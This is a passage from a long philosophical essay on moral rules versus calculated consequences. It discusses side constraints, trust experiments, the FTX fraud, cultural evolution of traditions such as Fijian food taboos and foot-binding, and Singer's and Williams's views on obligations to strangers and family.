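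Asking other people can help a lot. Suppose someone recognises 90 per cent of true exceptions but wrongly approves 5 per cent of ordinary breaches. In the first example r ÷ w had to exceed 495, and this person's ratio is only 18. If three such people must all agree and their mistakes are independent, they will recognise 73 per cent of true exceptions and wrongly approve only 1 ordinary breach in 8,000, which gives a ratio of over 5,800. But this doesn't work if they all want the same thing or learned their ethics from each other.

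### Rules that hold whatever the results

People who think of rules as side constraints don't need any of this arithmetic. Ross held that only a weightier duty can override a promise. Robert Nozick, an American political philosopher, argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that other people's rights limit what we may do in pursuing our goals. He held that when someone sacrifices one person to benefit others, even in the name of the good of society, one person bears the loss and different people get the benefit, because society is not a larger being that experiences both.

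Nozick saw that this leads to a puzzle. Suppose a gang will murder five people unless a bystander murders one. Someone who believes in a constraint against murder will say the bystander must not do it, even though the result will be five murders instead of one. If murder is so terrible, it seems strange to forbid the one act that would reduce the number of murders. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology.

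One reply is that each person is responsible mainly for what they do themselves. The bystander must avoid committing murder, and the gang is to blame for the other five. But the philosopher Frances Kamm imagines someone who has planted a bomb that will kill five people and can now stop it only by killing a sixth. Killing the sixth would reduce the number of people this person kills, yet it still seems wrong. The constraint therefore can't just be about minimizing the number of people one kills oneself.

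Kamm thinks the status of the possible victim explains this. If it were permissible to murder one person to prevent five murders, then everyone would be someone whom others may kill whenever that would prevent enough other murders. If it is not permissible, everyone has a higher status, including the five whom the gang murders. The gang violates their status but doesn't take it away. Shelly Kagan, a critic of such constraints, replied that people also have a kind of status if others must do whatever it takes to save them. Kamm's view protects people from being sacrificed but also limits what others may do to save them, and it isn't obvious why the protection matters more.

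Defenders of constraints can also reject the assumption behind the puzzle, which is that anyone who cares about something must want as much of it as possible. A person who values friendship wouldn't betray a friend to stop two strangers from betraying theirs. Similarly, someone can respect people's rights without trying to minimise the total number of violations. This seems the best reply, because it shows constraints are not contradictory. It won't persuade a consequentialist, who can accept the point about friendship and still think five murders are worse than one.

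Few people would keep every constraint whatever the consequences. Nozick left open whether people may violate rights to avoid a catastrophe, and many deontologists think they may. But then they have to say how bad the catastrophe must be. If it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five but right to do it to save a million, the threshold must lie somewhere in between, and any exact number looks arbitrary. Many useful distinctions have vague boundaries, such as the one between children and adults, so this objection isn't decisive. But it does mean that even people who believe in side constraints sometimes need to estimate results.

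### Whom people trust

Rule-keepers may also benefit from other people's trust. A person who would steal whenever their calculations favored it is a risky business partner, even if those calculations are usually good. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, suggest that this could help explain why people's gut reactions are often deontological. If people prefer partners who rule out certain acts, humans who had such reactions would have found it easier to get others to cooperate.

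To test whether people have this preference, the researchers told American participants about two people who had judged the footbridge case. One said it was better to save five lives than one, and the other said that killing was simply wrong. In one experiment, 219 participants imagined having up to 30 cents to invest with each person. The researchers would multiply whatever they sent, and the recipient could return some of it. Participants sent 63 per cent of the money to the person who had rejected the killing and 40 per cent to the other. Eighty per cent preferred to play with the person who had rejected it.

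Participants who would have pushed the stranger themselves sent about the same amount to each person and expected more back from the one who had refused to push, so participants weren't just favouring people who agreed with them. The money in this experiment was imaginary, but Everett and colleagues found the same pattern across their five studies, including games with real money. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful repeat by other researchers.

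The preference has limits, though. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, point out that earlier researchers had used only a small range of dilemmas and hadn't tested how the details of a case affect trust. In Edge's discussion *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, Kahneman asked whether people like deontologists or simply like those who seem trustworthy. Crockett answered that people can't see into others' minds, so they use moral judgements as clues to how others will behave.

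These clues may be misleading. In the first experiment in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, participants again thought that people who refused to sacrifice someone would be more trustworthy, but those people were no more trustworthy when they played the game. If this is generally true, anyone, including a fraudster, can gain trust by expressing firm principles, whether or not they deserve it.

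Utilitarians are committed to counting everyone's welfare equally and to sacrificing some people to save others. *The costs of being consequentialist* treats these commitments separately, calling the first impartial beneficence and the second instrumental harm. Everett, Colombatto and colleagues (2021) tested both in *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, using COVID-19 dilemmas with 23,929 participants in 22 countries.

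Three of the dilemmas concerned harm: whether to give young people priority for ventilators, consider ending a lockdown, or force people to carry tracking devices. The other two asked whether a country should keep medicine and protective equipment for its own citizens or send them where they were most needed. Participants rated how much they trusted leaders who had taken different positions, or voted for a leader who would manage a group's donation to UNICEF and could embezzle some of it, and many did both. They had less trust in leaders who supported instrumental harm and more in leaders who supported helping everyone impartially.

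This is encouraging for effective altruists, since it suggests that they can care about distant strangers without losing people's trust. But some participants who distrusted a leader for wanting to consider ending a lockdown may have done so because they expected bad results, not because they objected to weighing lives against other things. The dilemmas also didn't involve lying or stealing, which matter more when somebody is looking after other people's money.

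### The FTX fraud

According to Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, Sam Bankman-Fried went into finance after MacAskill told him that he might do more good by earning money to give away than by working for a charity. He founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, and then the FTX exchanges. At its peak his fortune exceeded 25 billion dollars, and FTX sources had earmarked 16.5 billion for effective altruist causes.

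FTX customers deposited money to trade. Bankman-Fried secretly let Alameda use their deposits, and the money went on investments, loan repayments, property and political donations. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about 8 billion dollars was missing. A jury convicted him a year later of seven charges of fraud and conspiracy, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

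Eight months before the collapse, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked him about an imaginary bet. There was a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of losing the one we have. Bankman-Fried said he would accept, provided that the new Earth really added as much value as the old one, and would keep accepting double or nothing. The expected value grows by 2 per cent each time:

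expected value after n bets = (0.51 × 2)ⁿ = 1.02ⁿ

chance that anything is left = 0.51ⁿ

After ten bets, the expected value is up 22 per cent, but the chance that anything is left is only 0.12 per cent, or about 1 in 840. The expected value rises only because someone who wins all ten bets ends up with 1,024 Earths. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness. A gambler who wanted their money to grow as fast as possible in the long run would stake only 2 per cent of it on each such bet.

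Bankman-Fried might defend his answer by saying that a second billion is worth as much as the first, because a donor can always find more lives to save. That is doubtful for a movement whose charities had already hired staff and made plans that relied on his support. But his attitude to risk doesn't explain the fraud by itself, because an honest person can make wild bets with their own money. FTX's customers hadn't agreed to bet and had no share in the winnings.

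Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, told the jury that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought that attempts to justify rules against lying and stealing on utilitarian grounds didn't work. She said he believed the only rule that mattered was to do whatever would produce the most utility, and that working with him had made her more willing to lie and steal. Ellison had pleaded guilty and hoped for a shorter sentence, so she had a reason to blame him. But his answers to Cowen fit her account. If her account is accurate, he had considered the arguments for using rules as tools and rejected them.

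Bankman-Fried's case supports those arguments. In 2008, Yudkowsky had said that he wouldn't steal from banks to fund altruistic projects. If secretly using customers' deposits would do more good in 1 case in 1,000, and the other assumptions in the first example hold, making exceptions would be worthwhile only for someone who is wrong in fewer than about 1 in 5,500 ordinary cases. Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues couldn't correct his mistakes as three independent people might, because they worked for him, and several also lived with him and shared his outlook.

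A utilitarian who follows Smart could say, probably correctly, that Bankman-Fried simply calculated badly, since he left out the likely harm to his customers and to the causes he supported. But people who use rules as tools do so to protect themselves from this kind of mistake. He could have avoided it without calculating anything if he had refused to use customers' deposits.

The two defences of rules would judge Bankman-Fried differently if his customers had lost nothing. After the collapse, some of FTX's investments rose in value, and in 2024 a court approved a plan to pay nearly all customers more than their accounts had been worth when it went bankrupt. Many still lost out because they missed a large rise in the price of bitcoin. But suppose Alameda's bets had paid off, every customer had got their money back without noticing anything, and the profits had saved thousands of lives. Someone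 who values rules only for their results would have to say that Bankman-Fried took a terrible risk and got lucky, while someone who believes in side constraints would say that he still wronged his customers by taking their money without asking. The judge who sentenced him took a similar view to the second, comparing him to a thief who bets stolen money in Las Vegas, wins, and pays back the victim.

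Leading effective altruists had warned against this sort of reasoning. In *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, MacAskill wrote that calculations that seem to justify harmful acts are almost never correct in practice. He added that harming people is plausibly wrong even when it leads to the best outcome, so he was allowing for uncertainty about moral theory as well as errors in calculation. Karnofsky argued in a September 2022 essay, *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, that effective altruism would be dangerous if people took its central idea too literally, and that its members mostly avoided this because they were moderate and cared about many other things.

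These warnings show that the fraud went against what the movement's leaders taught, but not that the leaders took enough care themselves. In March 2023, *Time* magazine reported that people who had worked with Bankman-Fried had warned several of the leaders about his conduct years earlier, after a group of staff left Alameda in 2018. According to Carmichael, MacAskill said after the collapse that he had thought worries about people misusing effective altruist ideas were speculative, and that he had probably been wrong.

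Critics go further and blame the philosophy. In *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk thinks that effective altruism's ideas made it easier for one of its supporters to justify fraud, though he considers it too simple to reject effective altruism for that reason alone. People who believe that their cause is vital to the world, and that they are vital to the cause, can easily persuade themselves that ordinary rules don't apply to them. Mounk compares effective altruism to Marxism in this respect. He illustrates the attitude with a story that he suspects is made up, about a philosopher who never returned a borrowed toaster because he could do more good by working on his thesis.

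Bankman-Fried's fraud has other possible explanations. Mounk himself suggests that a few years of great wealth may have changed Bankman-Fried's priorities, and points to the large sums he spent on luxury. Days after the collapse, Bankman-Fried also told a *Vox* journalist that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, though he later said he had meant only the way companies talk about ethics in public. And many people commit large frauds without any theory of how to do the most good, as Bernard Madoff did in an even larger investment fraud.

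Ellison's testimony is the best evidence that moral beliefs played a part, since she described how they had affected her own willingness to lie and steal. But the belief she described was that the rules against lying and stealing have no force of their own. Most effective altruist leaders rejected that belief, and someone could hold it without giving anything to charity. A single fraud also can't show whether people who hold it commit more crimes than others. To find out, researchers would have to compare many people in similar positions of trust, and nobody seems to have done this.

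FTX also lacked ordinary financial controls and a working board of directors. If people who didn't answer to Bankman-Fried had kept customers' deposits in separate accounts, he couldn't have lent that money to Alameda, whatever he believed about utility.

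## Tradition as a store of experience

FTX lacked controls that financial firms had developed in response to earlier frauds, such as keeping customers' money in separate accounts. A new manager can follow that practice without knowing its history. Defenders of tradition think people get much of their useful knowledge this way, by learning habits that work without learning the reasons for them.

### The classical arguments

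In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the British politician Edmund Burke objected to the French revolutionaries' attempt to redesign their society from abstract principles, arguing that no individual knows enough to do this. He suspected that each person's private stock of reason is small, and advised people to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". He thought the right balance of liberty and restraint varies with the circumstances, so it is foolish to settle it by an abstract rule. But he supported the English revolution of 1688 and the American one, and he wanted reformers to watch the effect of each step before taking the next.

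The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott thought some knowledge can't be written down. As Falck explains in *Romanticism in Politics*, Oakeshott distinguished technical knowledge, which people can put into rules, from practical knowledge, which they need to use those rules. A cookbook contains the technique of cooking, but a reader who has never cooked won't know when a sauce is about to separate. Adding more rules doesn't help because, as an essay published by the Foundation for Economic Education points out, the reader would need further rules to interpret those, and so on without end. Cooks learn by working beside someone who can already cook. If Oakeshott is right, a planner who asks farmers to write down how they farm will get only part of what they know.

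The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek tried to explain how good rules could arise without anyone designing them. He argued that different groups followed different rules of conduct, and that the groups whose rules worked better grew, attracted newcomers or were copied, even if nobody knew why the rules worked. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021) reprints a passage in which Hayek says that practically all advance beyond small hunting bands required people to break some of the innate rules that suited those bands. So on his account, the rules he defends began as violations of older ones. He also accepted that inherited law can go wrong. Econlib's *F.A. Hayek* gives the example of judge-made law that comes to favour a ruling elite, which legislators may have to correct.

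G. K. Chesterton's advice in *The Thing* (1929) is more modest. He imagined a fence across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser one tells him to find out what it is for before asking permission to remove it. Chesterton accepted that the purpose might turn out to be bad or outdated, so he was asking reformers to investigate rather than to leave every fence standing. Taken literally, though, his rule would protect a fence that never had a use. He also didn't share Hayek's confidence in whatever has survived. In *What's Wrong with the World*, he rejected the idea that a defeated cause has been disproved.

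### Plans that ignored local knowledge

The political scientist James C. Scott gave these arguments their best-known modern examples in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted forests that yielded more timber and had trees that were easier to count. Foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of Norway spruce, all the same age. The first crop grew very well, partly because it fed on soil that the old forest had built up. The second did much worse, and Scott cites production losses of 20 to 30 per cent. The foresters had cleared away undergrowth and dead wood, which removed much of what kept the soil fertile and sheltered the birds and insects that ate pests. The damage took about a century to become obvious. Villagers also lost firewood, fodder and medicinal plants, none of which appeared in the timber accounts.

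Scott tells a similar story about Tanzania, where the government moved at least 5 million people into planned villages between 1973 and 1976. Officials often chose sites near roads. Much of what farmers knew about the soil and rainfall of their old land was useless in the new places, and food production fell.

Scott set out to explain failures, so his cases can't show how often plans fail. He also thought the worst disasters required an authoritarian government and people too weak to resist it, so force may explain the disasters as much as ignorance does. Central planning sometimes works. People in parts of Asia and Africa had long inoculated each other with material from smallpox sores, which made the disease less deadly, but a campaign run by the World Health Organization eradicated it. Still, the forest is a striking case, because the mixed woodland had stayed fertile for centuries although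 neither the villagers nor the foresters understood the soil.

### How customs improve without anyone understanding them

People learn customs from each other, and researchers who study cultural evolution describe how customs can improve in three steps. First, people do the same task in different ways, because they experiment, make mistakes or meet strangers. Learners then copy selectively, preferring people who seem healthy, skilled or successful. Finally, they keep what they have copied and pass it on, whether or not they know why it works.

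Even a slight preference can change a whole population, but slowly. Suppose 1 per cent of cooks soak a poisonous root before cooking it and, because their families look healthier, learners are 10 per cent more likely to copy them than other cooks. The ratio of soakers to non-soakers then grows by a tenth each generation, so it takes about 48 generations, or well over a thousand years, before half the cooks soak. If learners are twice as likely to copy a soaker, it takes seven generations.

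In *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich (2010) looked for this process in three Fijian villages. Large reef fish there can carry ciguatera toxins, which can harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. In a random sample of adults, 58 per cent had suffered fish poisoning at least once. Of the women asked about 17 foods, more than 87 per cent said pregnant women must avoid rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle, all of which can be toxic. Far fewer said this about any harmless food.

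| Period of a woman's life | Poisonings per year | Reduction from the rest of adult life |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of adult life | 0.070 | – |
| Whole of pregnancy | 0.043 | 39% |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 | 31% |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 | 61% |

Henrich and Henrich put the reduction during pregnancy at 30 per cent, which matches the figure for the last 28 weeks. Many women can't stand the smell of fish in the first three months, so the figure for the whole pregnancy is partly due to nausea.

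The numbers come from 75 women's memories of 269 pregnancies. Because nearly everyone keeps the taboos, the researchers couldn't compare women who kept them with women who didn't, and they acknowledge that something else may have lowered the rates. But women reported craving fish while breastfeeding, which makes the low rate in that period harder to explain without the taboos.

The average woman spends 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos account for the whole difference, they prevent about one poisoning over a lifetime for every four women. No woman could detect an effect that small from her own experience, and fewer than 5 per cent said that experience had taught them anything about the taboos. Most had learned from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Almost a quarter also named "wise women", whom villagers respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth.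 Copying such people can correct mistakes that families would otherwise hand down.

Some mistakes go uncorrected. Between 13 and 37 per cent of the women also avoided safe foods such as octopus and freshwater eel. Some may have extended the useful taboo on moray eels to freshwater eels, which the villagers think look similar.

### Faith or taste?

Joseph Henrich's favourite example of copying without understanding, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), is the preparation of manioc, also called cassava. Some varieties contain dangerous amounts of cyanide. Among the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon, women spend about a quarter of their day making the root safe. The anthropologist Darna Dufour measured the cyanide at each stage and found almost none at the end. Boiling removes the bitterness and most of the poison. The women then leave the manioc for a few days, which removes a residue that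 could cause goitre or nerve damage over many years. Henrich argued that nobody could have connected such slow harm with skipping the last step, so people must take that step on faith.

Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, suggest a simpler reason. Dufour told them that waiting gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may have come to like the taste because their tradition got them used to it. If taste is the reason, the case is poor evidence that people copy blindly, but still good evidence that a practice can protect people in a way they don't know about.

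Such protection can fail suddenly. A reader commenting on Mercier and Morin's essay quotes the Swedish doctor Hans Rosling, who investigated an outbreak of paralysis in Mozambique in 1981. Everyone there knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but nobody had seen what happened to people who skipped this. After a terrible harvest, the government offered record prices for processed cassava. Farmers sold all they had, came home hungry and ate the roots straight from the field. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues more generally that people who don't know why a technique works will struggle to adapt it when conditions change.

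### The wheel experiments

In 2019, Maxime Derex and three colleagues studied the process in the laboratory. They asked French students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each student had five attempts, then passed the last two designs and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five. The wheel rolls faster when the weights are close to the centre, and a centre of mass away from the axle can give it a better start.

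On the last attempt, the wheels of the first students in the chains averaged 124 metres an hour, and those of the fifth students averaged 146. The highest possible speed was about 154. Afterwards each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair was faster. The first students scored 4.6 on average and the fifth 4.5, so the students' understanding apparently hadn't improved along with the wheels.

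Students in other chains could also pass on a written theory, but this did not speed up progress. Many inherited a theory about only one of the two factors, which led them to try a narrower range of designs and learn less about the other factor.

A team in Lyon doubted the test of understanding. One of its members explains in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that students could answer "no difference" to every question, although that was never correct. The team built its own wheel and wrote longer tests without that option, and found that understanding rose along with speed. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran the experiment again with 90 people in Gothenburg. Participants' written theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories went with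 faster wheels, but scores on the original kind of test were unrelated to either. The researchers concluded that the test was flawed because it asked people to compare pictures of wheels after they had practised building them.

Derex's group has since found a way around the problem of measuring understanding. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex ran chains with 900 people in all for *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*. Some people saw a wheel, and others saw only four sliders that followed the same hidden rules. For a third group, the researchers assigned payoffs to slider positions at random, so there was nothing to understand. Results improved over the generations even in that group, because people kept slider positions that had given high payoffs. But people did better when there was a pattern to find, mainly because the pattern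 helped them early on.

So understanding isn't necessary for improvement, although it helps. This result is limited, because everyone in these experiments saw an exact score within moments of each attempt. Someone who changes how she prepares manioc may not see the effects for years, and may never connect them with the change.

### Why copying pays, and when it stops paying

Copying also risks picking up something outdated. *Why Copy Others?* (Rendell and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition with a 10,000-euro prize for the best strategy in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours, whose payoffs changed over time. In each round, a simulated individual could try a new behaviour, observe someone else's or use one it already knew. Only using a known behaviour earned anything, and individuals with higher average earnings had more offspring.

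In a tournament of 104 strategies, the winner learned almost entirely by observing others, even though observers learned nothing new from more than half of all observations in the first stage. When the organisers changed the winning strategy so that it could learn only by trying things itself, it came last among the finalists. Copying worked because individuals mostly used the best behaviour they knew. The payoffs followed an exponential distribution, so most were low and a few were high. If the average payoff is 1, a behaviour picked at random is worth 1 on average, but the better of two is worth 1.5 and the best of three about 1.8. An observer gets the benefit of that choice without having to try the alternatives.

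But strategies that won the tournament tended to do badly when everyone used them, because they depended on other individuals to discover things. The anthropologist Alan Rogers had found an extreme version of this problem in a mathematical model, which he used as a thought experiment in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988).

Suppose the right practice is worth 10 points. People who work it out for themselves always find it but spend 4 points doing so, which leaves 6. Copiers spend nothing and imitate a random member of the previous generation. In each generation there is a chance, u, that conditions change and every old practice stops working. If p is the share of people who copy, then, in the form that *Does Culture Evolve?* gives:

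chance that a copied practice works = (1 − u)(1 − p) ÷ [1 − p(1 − u)]

The table assumes that u is 20 per cent.

| Share who copy | Chance that a copied practice works | Copier's average score | Population's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 80% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 67% | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| 62.5% | 60% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 29% | 2.9 | 3.2 |

The share of copiers grows as long as they do better than other people, and it stops growing at 62.5 per cent. The average score is then 6, the same as if nobody copied. *Model 18*, a tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, calls this Rogers' paradox and notes that another way of learning avoids it.

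One such strategy is to copy first, check whether the practice works and work out a new one only if it doesn't. If checking doesn't lower anyone's score and everyone does this, a copied practice works 80 per cent of the time, and the average score is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. The gain over 6 comes entirely from people who notice when a practice fails. Inherited practice is therefore most valuable in a society where people can see these failures and are free to respond.

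### When a tradition deserves trust

These models and cases suggest four conditions for trusting a tradition. One is a stable environment. The winning program in the tournament gave old information less weight in a way that people could apply to customs:

expected value now = w × (1 − q)ⁱ + m × [1 − (1 − q)ⁱ]

Here w is how well the practice worked when somebody last checked, i is the number of years since then, q is the chance that conditions change in any given year, and m is the value of an average alternative. If q is 1 per cent, a result from 50 years ago still gets 60 per cent of the weight. If q is 10 per cent, it gets 0.5 per cent. The age of the custom doesn't appear in the formula, so an ancient fishing rule can still be up to date if villagers test it every season.

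A tradition also needs many trials, with enough variety for people to compare. Thousands of cooks provide many more trials than a few dozen competing societies, so Hayek's argument is stronger for cooking than for constitutions. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate that competition between groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread a single custom. Groups also win or lose with all their customs at once, so a society that prospers because of its irrigation will pass on its superstitions too.

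The third condition is that people select for the outcome one cares about. Learners copy whoever looks successful, which often means rich, powerful or well married, so a custom that raises a family's status but damages its health can spread for centuries.

Finally, the people who bear a tradition's burdens must also receive its benefits. If slaves suffer and their owners prosper, ambitious neighbours will copy the owners, and the slaves' experience will have no influence on what people pass on.

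### Foot-binding, taboos and new dangers

Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for most of a thousand years, usually starting when the girls were between about five and eight. They folded the toes under the sole and forced up the arch until the foot was permanently deformed. Steven Cummings and colleagues examined elderly women in Beijing in the 1990s. Among those over 80, 38 per cent of women with bound feet had fallen in the past year, compared with 19 per cent of women without bound feet.

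Foot-binding easily meets the conditions of stability and many trials but fails the other two. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that families kept binding because a girl with natural feet would struggle to marry well, so no family could safely stop alone. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), argued that binding also kept young girls sitting at home spinning and weaving, and that it declined when factory cloth made that work worthless. On both accounts, parents copied what was good for a family's prospects, and the practice harmed small girls who couldn't refuse. A follower of Burke who considered only the custom's age would have badly misjudged it.

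Food taboos show that customs of the same kind can differ greatly. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites evidence from several countries that taboos on milk, eggs, fruit and meat contribute to undernutrition in mothers and unborn children. In the Eastern Cape of South Africa, some women blamed children's ringworm on fish, potatoes or peaches eaten during pregnancy. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* found no established link between the forbidden foods and the feared effects. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* reports that in Indonesian fishing villages, 32 per cent of mothers ate fish in the wet season when their child did not, because people believed that fish gave small children allergies or upset stomachs.

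The difference may come from the feedback people get. Fijian villagers know which fish are dangerous because most adults have been poisoned, and the symptoms are obvious. Poor nutrition harms a child slowly, with no single meal to blame. A mother who keeps a taboo and has a small, weak child has no reason to suspect the taboo, though she would remember breaking it if she later had a sick child.

For some problems no tradition exists. People have long experience of epidemics, which gives them some guidance on a new virus. The port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, was already isolating travellers from plague areas in 1377. But nobody has inherited experience of preventing human extinction, and the fact that people have always managed before is very weak evidence that they would survive such a danger. General advice from tradition, such as keeping reserves and not letting one person control everything,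 may still help.

### What Mill and Popper replied

Mill, who defended moral rules as the lessons of human history, was much more critical of custom in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought other people's experience might be too narrow, or they might have misinterpreted it. Even a correct interpretation might not suit someone with an unusual character or in unusual circumstances. He also thought that a person who follows a good custom only because it is the custom gets no practice in judging and choosing. Evidence that the custom works doesn't answer this last objection, nor does it address the reasons of someone who keeps a custom out of loyalty to their community.

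In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill added that people can't know from experience which of two arrangements is better if they have only tried one. Men had ruled almost everywhere, so the age of the arrangement was no evidence about whether equality would work better. This is the condition about variety, and many of the most widespread customs don't meet it. Mill wanted people to be free to try different ways of living, partly because others could learn from the results.

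The philosopher Karl Popper agreed with Burke that people can't start from nothing. In a 1948 lecture on tradition, he said that people need inherited practices to make social life predictable, and that most scientific knowledge is itself inherited. But he distinguished accepting a tradition from criticising it, and pointed to ancient Greek thinkers who handed down their theories together with the habit of questioning them. In politics he recommended "piecemeal social engineering", meaning small reforms whose results people can check and reverse. Burke similarly advised watching each step, but Popper also expected reformers to look for harmful customs. Popper's approach resembles the strategy that escapes Rogers' paradox, in which people start from what they have inherited and replace what fails.

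### Changing other people's practices

Suppose a nutrition charity wants pregnant and breastfeeding women in places like Yasawa, the Fijian island in the study, to eat more fish. If it persuaded 1,000 of them to ignore the taboos, and the taboos work as well as Henrich and Henrich think, it would cause about 12 extra poisonings over the last 28 weeks of pregnancy and 43 more in each year of breastfeeding. The programme would still look successful in a trial that measured only protein intake. But the taboos don't cover most kinds of fish, so the charity could get nearly all the benefit by recommending those.

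The Indonesian taboo is a better target, since it keeps fish, a nourishing food, from small children and its supposed benefits are doubtful. But mothers said they waited until a child had stopped breastfeeding or could eat unmashed rice, so the rule may also protect infants from fish bones. The charity could offer boneless, mashed fish to a few dozen willing families and watch for allergies before going further.

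Donors can't always expect an explanation of a useful custom, because the people who keep it may not know what it does. But they can ask who benefits from it, who is harmed and whether those harmed could refuse. If it harms children for the benefit of adults, its age should count for very little. Asking only elders won't answer these questions, since they have often done well under the existing rules.

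A custom that families keep because their neighbours do may also need a campaign that persuades many families at once. Chinese reformers formed associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. This meant girls with natural feet could still find husbands, whereas persuading one family at a time would have left the first daughters without them. By Mackie's figures, the share of women with bound feet in one district south of Beijing fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to almost zero in 1919.

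Donors should apply the condition about costs and benefits to themselves too. When a new crop or cooking method fails, the villagers go hungry, while the donor loses only a grant. A charity can reduce this danger by letting people choose whether to take part, keeping the old seeds and tools available, and returning after several seasons. It should also look for customs it might upset by accident, as the buyers in Mozambique did when the high prices they paid for processed cassava changed how people cooked.

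## The objection from loyalty to family, country and faith

A Fijian woman might keep her grandmother's food taboos because they prevent poisoning, or because they are her people's customs. If custom is her reason, evidence about which fish are poisonous is beside the point. Many people support their family, church or country out of the same kind of loyalty, and think they owe them something they don't owe strangers. Someone who thinks this can accept all of GiveWell's estimates and still object that impartial calculation gets people's obligations wrong.

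### Singer's argument about distance

Peter Singer wrote his essay about the drowning child in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. By his figures, keeping them alive for a year would cost 464 million pounds, and donors had given about 65 million.

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, assumes that it is bad for people to suffer or die because they have no food, shelter or medical care, and argues that people ought to prevent bad things when they can do so "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance". Someone who wades into a pond to save a drowning child follows this principle, because muddy clothes matter far less than the child's life. The principle applies regardless of distance or how many other people could help, so it also covers a refugee ten thousand miles away.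 Singer also offers a weaker version, under which people have to give up only things that have no moral significance, such as new clothes they don't need for warmth. He thought even this would greatly change how people in rich countries live.

He allowed one practical reason for starting nearby: people may understand a neighbour's needs better. But he thought that fast transport and relief organisations' experts had largely removed this advantage. A 2024 essay in The New Atlantis gives it more weight. If one child is drowning in front of you and another is drowning on a livestream from China, you should obviously help the one you can reach, and the urge to act is a sign of where you can be useful. This is a good reason to save the nearer child, but it depends on where your help will work, so it doesn't count against paying for nets that reliably reach children in Ituri.

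Few people think distance in itself changes what we owe someone. A father doesn't owe his daughter less because she has moved to Australia. In *Outsiders*, Singer (2004) says that he knows of nobody who disputes this part of his argument, and that his critics object instead to treating strangers like family, friends or fellow citizens.

Singer's principle leaves more room for such relationships than it seems to, because he counts "doing something that is wrong in itself" as a possible sacrifice of comparable importance. Someone who thinks it is wrong to neglect their parents can therefore accept the principle and still refuse to give away money their parents need. Singer needs a separate argument about what people owe their parents to show that this person should give the money away.

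### Obligations and feelings

A special obligation is a duty to a particular person or group that comes from a relationship or past dealings with them, which is different from feeling attached to them. A father who feels nothing for his son still owes him food and a home, and the son can fairly complain if he doesn't get them, while a woman who adores her neighbour's daughter doesn't owe the girl school fees. Evidence that people feel more for those close to them therefore doesn't settle what they owe.

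Bernard Williams thought impartial theories misunderstand how people relate to their own commitments. In 1973 he imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George strongly opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. A utilitarian would tell George to accept, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly.

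Williams objected that this treats George's convictions as one more preference to add to everyone else's. A person has integrity, in Williams's sense, when they act from the convictions that make them who they are. If George must drop his convictions whenever the total comes out against them, his actions are no longer really his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* traces the problem to the consequentialist idea that only results matter, not who brings them about. On that view, George is as responsible for what his replacement does as for what he does himself.

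Williams later imagined a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might defend his choice to save her by saying that she is his wife and that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams said this defence gives the man "one thought too many". His wife would hope that he saved her simply because she was his wife. On this view, even a husband who acted at once would have the wrong reason if he relied on a general rule about wives.

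More generally, Williams denied that every particular obligation must rest on a general one. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Bernard Williams* describes Singer's step from one child in a pond to every dying child as a classic example of the reasoning Williams rejected. If Williams is right, someone can have an obligation to save the child in front of them without having the same obligation to every child in danger. But a person who wades into the pond and ignores an equally easy rescue elsewhere still seems to owe some explanation.

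### Morality learned in a community

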